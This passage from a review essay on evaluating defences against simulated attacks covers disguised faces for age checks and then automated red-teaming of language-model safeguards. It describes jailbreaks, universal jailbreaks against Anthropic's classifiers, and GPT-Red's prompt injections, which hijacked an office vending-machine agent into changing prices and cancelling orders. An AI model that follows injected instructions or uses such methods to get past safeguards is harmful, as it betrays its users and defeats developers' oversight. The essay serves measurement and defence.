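They measured accuracy on 2,556 faces with makeup added by the same software. Removing the makeup raised the share correctly classified as minors or adults from 82.8% to 88.6% and cut the average age error from 6.6 years to 5.7. The abstract describes an improvement on "digitally simulated and real makeup images", but these figures come only from digital makeup. The paper also doesn't give the estimator's accuracy on the same faces before the software added makeup, so readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy the method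 recovered.

Two other collections, with 3,000 and 355 photographs, show people wearing real makeup. Neither includes the people's true ages or photographs of them without makeup. After DiffClean processed the images, the average estimated age fell from 22.4 to 21.3 in the larger collection and from 24.6 to 22.6 in the smaller one. Individual estimates in the larger collection rose or fell by about three years on average.

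Gavas and colleagues interpret these changes as corrections of errors caused by makeup. That may be right, but nobody can tell whether the new estimates are more accurate without knowing the true ages. The method could also change the estimated age of someone who wears no makeup. Running it on bare faces would measure that side effect, much as a null edit measures the side effects of an image editor.

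### Learning the editor instead of the disguise

A defence trained on edited images can learn to recognise the model that edited them. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, found this problem in detectors of AI-edited images. Many image generators compress and rebuild the whole image even when they change only a small part, which leaves a faint trace throughout.

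One detector labelled 91% of real photographs as fake after they were put through this process unedited. Replacing the AI-generated parts of edited pictures with real content changed the share labelled fake by only about one percentage point, so the detector was responding almost entirely to the trace the process leaves.

Two commercial detectors correctly classified more than 90% of ordinary edited and unedited pictures. When the edited pictures lacked the trace outside the altered region, accuracy fell to about 55%, even though they still contained AI-generated content. Half of the test pictures were unedited, and the detectors still recognised nearly all of those, but they missed almost nine in ten of the edited ones.

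An age check could fail in the same way. Suppose a developer uses an image editor to add beards to children's photographs and leaves all the other training photographs untouched. The trace the editor leaves in the edited photographs then identifies every disguised child. A model that learns this trace will do very well on new images from the same editor, but a photograph of a child wearing a physical false beard doesn't contain it.

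Null edits can reveal this mistake. If a model refuses adults' faces after they pass through the editor unchanged, it is probably responding to the trace. Developers can also put null edits of both children and adults in the training set, so the trace no longer indicates a disguise. This may not be enough, because the editor can leave other marks around the beard. Nebioglu and colleagues found that training on images with and without the trace made their detectors only slightly more robust.

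Unwanted edits can also make a simulation bad for training even when its success rate matches the real attack's. Suppose real and edited beards both fool a model 30% of the time, but the edited ones work because the editor also makes the jaw look older. Training on the edited images could teach the model to ignore the jaw, which would stop the edited beards but leave real ones as effective as before, and only a test with real beards would reveal the problem.

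### Varied attacks and attackers who adapt

Recent work on patches supports training on a wider variety of attacks. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* introduced a collection of 94 kinds of digital patch, and training existing defences on it improved average precision by about 15%. The researchers also found that natural-looking patches were hard to stop mainly because they differed from the patches used to train the defences, and less because of their fine detail, which is the usual explanation.

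However, many of the defences did much worse against attacks redesigned to get past them. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that this can happen with real objects too. To test an age check for this, a team could let adult volunteers try several props against the retrained model and use the results to choose what to try next.

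## What the evidence implies for automated red-teaming of AI safeguards

Like vendors of age checks, developers of language models need to know whether people will get past their safeguards, such as classifiers, filters and trained refusals meant to stop misuse. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and developers increasingly use another model to do the attacking. Text prompts involve no printing, makeup or cameras, so these tests avoid the largest source of error in simulated physical attacks. They can still mislead, because the prompts may differ from those that people write and the system tested may differ from the product.

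### One model attacks and another keeps score

Perez, Huang and colleagues set out the basic design for automated red-teaming in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier judged whether each answer was offensive. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive answer, more than 18,000 in total. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks by human testers with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), less than a tenth of the number of questions the model wrote.

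Perez and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacking model for drawing offensive answers. Its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the same word. The model had found one weakness and kept returning to it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the standard correction for prompts that resemble each other:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

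where n is the number of prompts, m the number in each family of similar prompts, and ρ the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 150 unrelated ones.

Lack of variety in automated attacks remained a problem for years. According to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, automated attackers often repeated known tactics or produced new ones that didn't work. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the company's more recent attacker, which trains against many defending models at once. When they trained it against a single defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attack.

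GPT-Red mainly writes prompt injections, which are instructions meant to make a model disobey its developer or user. These appear in the chat or in material that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. GPT-Red tests a draft on the defending model and revises it based on the result. Programs and model judges reject attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

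### What remains of the physical gap

A generated prompt is itself an attack, rather than a depiction of one like a simulated beard, because anybody could send the same text to the same system. The making and capture stages of a physical attack therefore don't apply.

Anyone can also copy a working prompt exactly, whereas a child who copies a friend's drawn moustache has to draw it again. One success can therefore matter more for a chatbot than for an age check, which makes the worst case more important relative to the expected success rate. But the developer can update a central safeguard as soon as it learns of the prompt.

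An attack with hidden instructions has a step similar to the making stage of a physical attack, because the attacker has to get the text in front of the agent. In GPT-Red's tests, the software usually inserts the attack at a chosen point, such as one search result, so the success rate applies only when the agent reads the text. A real attacker might publish a malicious page that no agent opens.

Some image attacks reach an agent without passing through a camera. Wallace and colleagues also train with images delivered as files or screenshots, so the test uses the same digital form as the attack would. But when an assistant views a printed sign through a phone, or a robot views a patch on a table, printing, lighting and viewing angle degrade the image as usual. For robots, the physical evidence described earlier consists of nine runs on one machine.

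Even in plain text, a model may generate different attacks from the ones people write. In the study by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the questions from paid human attackers were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those in the first automated set and at most 19% of those in any set made with reinforcement learning. The researchers concluded that people and models find different failures. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) criticizes automated methods for usually starting from fixed categories of risk without considering who the attacker is. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) acknowledges that its attacker was not specifically trained or evaluated in languages other than English.

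Rules meant to make attacks realistic can also limit their range. In the part of GPT-Red's training that covers forbidden requests, the software discards attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. This stops the attacking model from earning rewards for nonsense, but a person trying to get past a safeguard doesn't have to sound plausible.

A generator may also refuse to write some attacks, as the commercial image editor refused to alter many photographs of minors. Large developers can avoid most of these refusals by using "helpful-only" models, which they have not trained to refuse. Outside testers who rely on public models may get few attacks in the most dangerous categories, and they should report how many requests the generator refused.

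### Synthetic prompts and human attempts

The most useful comparison of automated and human tests comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic trained two classifiers to block dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reads the user's input and the other reads the model's answer as it appears. Other models generated the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

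The team first tested a prototype with human participants, using ten forbidden questions. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom were active, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on nearly all the questions in a field. The researchers estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model would give, though nine answered more than six at that standard. No report matched the helpful-only model's detail on more than five questions. However, the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few companies could have used it.

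The team then built a more practical version and tested it with thousands of synthetic prompts about chemical weapons, including kinds of attack missing from the classifiers' training data. The classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and raised the refusal rate on a sample of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

The researchers measured the 86% after removing every synthetic prompt that failed on a helpful-only model, so it does not mean that most jailbreak attempts work on an unprotected model. A separate test used prompts sampled from the human exercise without this filtering, and the rates there were far lower.

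| Prompts | Helpful-only model | Model with ordinary safety training | Same model with classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | about 16% | about 14% | 0.5% |
| Synthetic | nearly 100%, by selection | 86% | 4.4% |

The rates for human prompts were probably low because people trying to get past the classifiers had often changed the question so much that even an unrestricted model's answer was not harmful.

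Dividing each human rate by the 16% for the helpful-only model gives a fairer comparison. The results are about 88% without classifiers and 3% with them, close to the synthetic rates of 86% and 4.4%. The match may be partly luck, because the two tests used different classifiers, subjects and grading rules, and the human rates are rounded. But most of the apparent gap between the human and synthetic rates comes from the choice of denominator.

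An average rate is a poor guide to the best attack, though. No single method in the synthetic test got answers to all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the new classifiers would also stop universal jailbreaks. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get a classifier-guarded system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chats. Four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

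Nobody succeeded in the first five days, so a challenge that ended then would have had no successes. The company also announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more effort. The public result is consistent with the earlier human test. If each active participant counts as one trial, the earlier test's zero successes among 183 people are compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.6%, and the public challenge's one success among 339 is a rate of 0.3%.

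Anthropic notes that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, which a person without expertise could not easily judge. The company also left the classifiers unchanged for the week, whereas in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and repair weaknesses. Both differences suggest that the challenge overstated the danger, but a determined attacker could spend much longer than a week.

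The exercises also revealed faults outside the classifiers. One early report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found that the software had kept releasing text briefly after a classifier flagged it. They did not count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a test of the classifiers alone, but a user of the complete system would still have received the text.

Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grader with answers that earned points but that the researchers considered much less useful than a helpful-only model's. The grader in the public challenge instead refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, which is small for an average but could matter when only four people succeed.

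The blogger and programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that an attack that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues reply in effect that a dangerous project has many steps, so someone without expertise needs reliable answers to most of them. That is a good reason to treat universal jailbreaks as the most serious kind, but other jailbreaks still matter, especially since a person with some expertise may need only one answer. The paper reports partial successes, so readers can apply a stricter standard.

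### Comparing successive safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of the system. It counts a "high-risk vulnerability" when an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. It divides the number of vulnerabilities by the number of attempts because the versions received different amounts of testing.

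| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The counts are too small to establish the paper's claim that the production version, which has the lowest rate, is the most robust. If the first and last versions were equally vulnerable, the last would still have one vulnerability or none in about 15% of such comparisons. This calculation treats attempts as independent, although one person usually makes many attempts while developing a single idea. Kaur argues that a whole adaptive campaign should count as one trial, which would make the sample far smaller.

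The order may well be right, because all three later versions evaluate the user's input and the model's answer together, a change Anthropic made to fix known weaknesses in the first. The production version refused 0.050% of ordinary traffic, which is less than the first version (0.073%) but more than the two in between (0.038% and 0.036%). Part of its advantage over those two could therefore come from being slightly stricter.

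A failure to find a universal jailbreak also reflects who did the testing, as much as it reflects the safeguard. Participants in the paid programme found no universal jailbreak for the third version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham and colleagues also replayed about 7,000 recorded human exchanges to compare individual classifiers. Replaying exchanges is cheaper than running a new human exercise and uses attacks that people really wrote, but those people were attacking an earlier system and could not respond to the new one. For combinations of two classifiers, the researchers chose the weighting that did best on the same exchanges, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

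### A trained attacker against people

OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios copied from a 2025 prompt-injection challenge. According to the company's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

Part of this difference comes from testing drafts on the defender. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test drafts first. Training also helped, since GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of tries. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, because people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it never considers.

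OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The new model's failure rate depends heavily on the test:

- 0.05% for GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in the chat;
- under 4% for GPT-Red's attempts in the copied challenge;
- between 11% and 50% for attacks, scenarios and whole fields of work that the researchers had kept out of training, including some of the strongest attacks.

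The lowest figure is the least informative about new attackers, because the attacker used to test the defence had also helped train it. The held-out tests are a better guide, although the researchers made some of them deliberately hard.

GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack that people had written for the 2025 challenge, after the researchers corrected one grading error. Those attacks targeted older models, so the result does not show how well people would do if they could adapt their attacks to GPT-5.6.

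Wallace and colleagues say that their copy of the challenge overstates real attackers' success because it leaves out protections around the model. They also tested a complete system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, which included changing a price and cancelling a customer's order. The simulation predicted the live result well, probably because the copy closely matched the real agent. This was only one system, however, and in another experiment attacks designed for one model often failed on others.

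### Attempts, prompts and judges

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions simply because the two rates are based on different numbers of attempts.

In one study, a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method was scored on the most harmful of 392 responses to each question, and the older one on a single response. A question that draws a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of drawing at least one in 392 tries, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

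Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered questions to one model 50 times each, and 83% of the questions drew at least one response that counted as harmful. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model. The two scores came from different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success could come from repeated attempts.

The choice of questions also matters. The same collection of 160 "harmful" questions included one about how adult content creators manage their online presence. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten questions in the political activities category, and that seven were borderline. A high success rate on such questions may mean that the model is helpful rather than unsafe.

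Finally, the judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge counts, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the reported rate will on average be

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

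False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, as they should be with a good safeguard. Suppose the true success rate is 0.1%, and the judge correctly identifies 90% of real successes but also labels 1% of failures as successes. The measured success rate will be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the reported successes will be mistakes. People should therefore check the reported successes by hand, which is practical when there are few of them.

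*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much automated judges disagree by applying eight of them to the same 1,040 responses from two models under one attack. The newer model's reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. One judge rated the older model as more vulnerable (4.4%, against 1.9% for the newer), while another rated the newer model as more vulnerable (7.7%, against 3.5% for the older). A human reader found little difference between the two, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

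Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of harm. One judge may count any response that isn't a refusal as harmful, while another may count only text that could really hurt someone. Some of it is error, as when a judge flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels are a reference point but aren't definitive, because they come from one person.

All eight judges did agree that a second attack was far stronger than the first, but their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. As with simulated disguises, a test can rank two very unequal attacks correctly without measuring their success rates accurately. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They recommend checking the judge against a small set of human labels and trying more than one judge before comparing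 models.

### Finding failures and estimating risk

The practical case for automated red-teaming is strong. OpenAI argues that human red-teaming takes too long and produces too few examples to train a model on. An automated attacker can test every new version before release, and each failure it finds is real if the test allows only what an attacker could do and a person confirms the result. Critics mostly accept this. Chouldechova and colleagues say that red-teaming is valuable as an "existence proof" that a system can fail, but they object to using success rates to rank systems or methods.

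An attack success rate can be useful for comparing versions of one product if the questions, number of attempts, judge and surrounding safeguards stay the same. It is much weaker evidence once developers have trained the product against the attacker used to test it. It does not estimate how often misuse will succeed in practice, because that also depends on who tries, what they ask for, how long they persist and what happens after the first refusal.

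Clean results also have limits, though Kaur argues that they have some value. If none of 520 independent prompts succeeds, the true success rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.57%. This is useful evidence against a failure that occurs once in 100 prompts, but the same test would miss one that occurs once in 10,000 prompts 95% of the time.

Kaur recommends a positive control: running the same attacks on a model known to give harmful answers. If the attacks fail there too, their failure on the protected model doesn't show whether its safeguards work. The helpful-only model in Anthropic's tests was such a control, and its 16% success rate on human prompts made it possible to interpret the other rates for these prompts.

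The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. The next steps are to list the safeguards, collect evidence, plan regular reassessments and decide whether all this is enough. The evidence can include human red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts and automated attacks, run on single components or on all the safeguards together. The institute also advises developers to have outsiders gather or review the evidence.

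Its list of safeguards includes measures to keep dangerous users from gaining access and measures to keep the protection effective over time. Only sending prompts to a model tests neither, just as testing an age estimator alone leaves out liveness checks and retry limits. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case, a structured argument that links such test results to a decision about whether a system is safe enough to use.

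The largest gap in the evidence is still the lack of data on what real attackers send. Kaur compared two widely used sets of test prompts with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found them clearly different, as expected, since the test prompts are supposed to resemble attacks. It is unknown whether they do, because Kaur found no large public collection of real attack traffic. Kaur considers it more urgent to build one than to enlarge the existing benchmarks. Developers have some of this traffic in their logs, although a successful attack that no classifier flagged would be hard to find there. They could publish how common each broad kind of attempt is without releasing the prompts, which would let outside testers weight their results by what people try.
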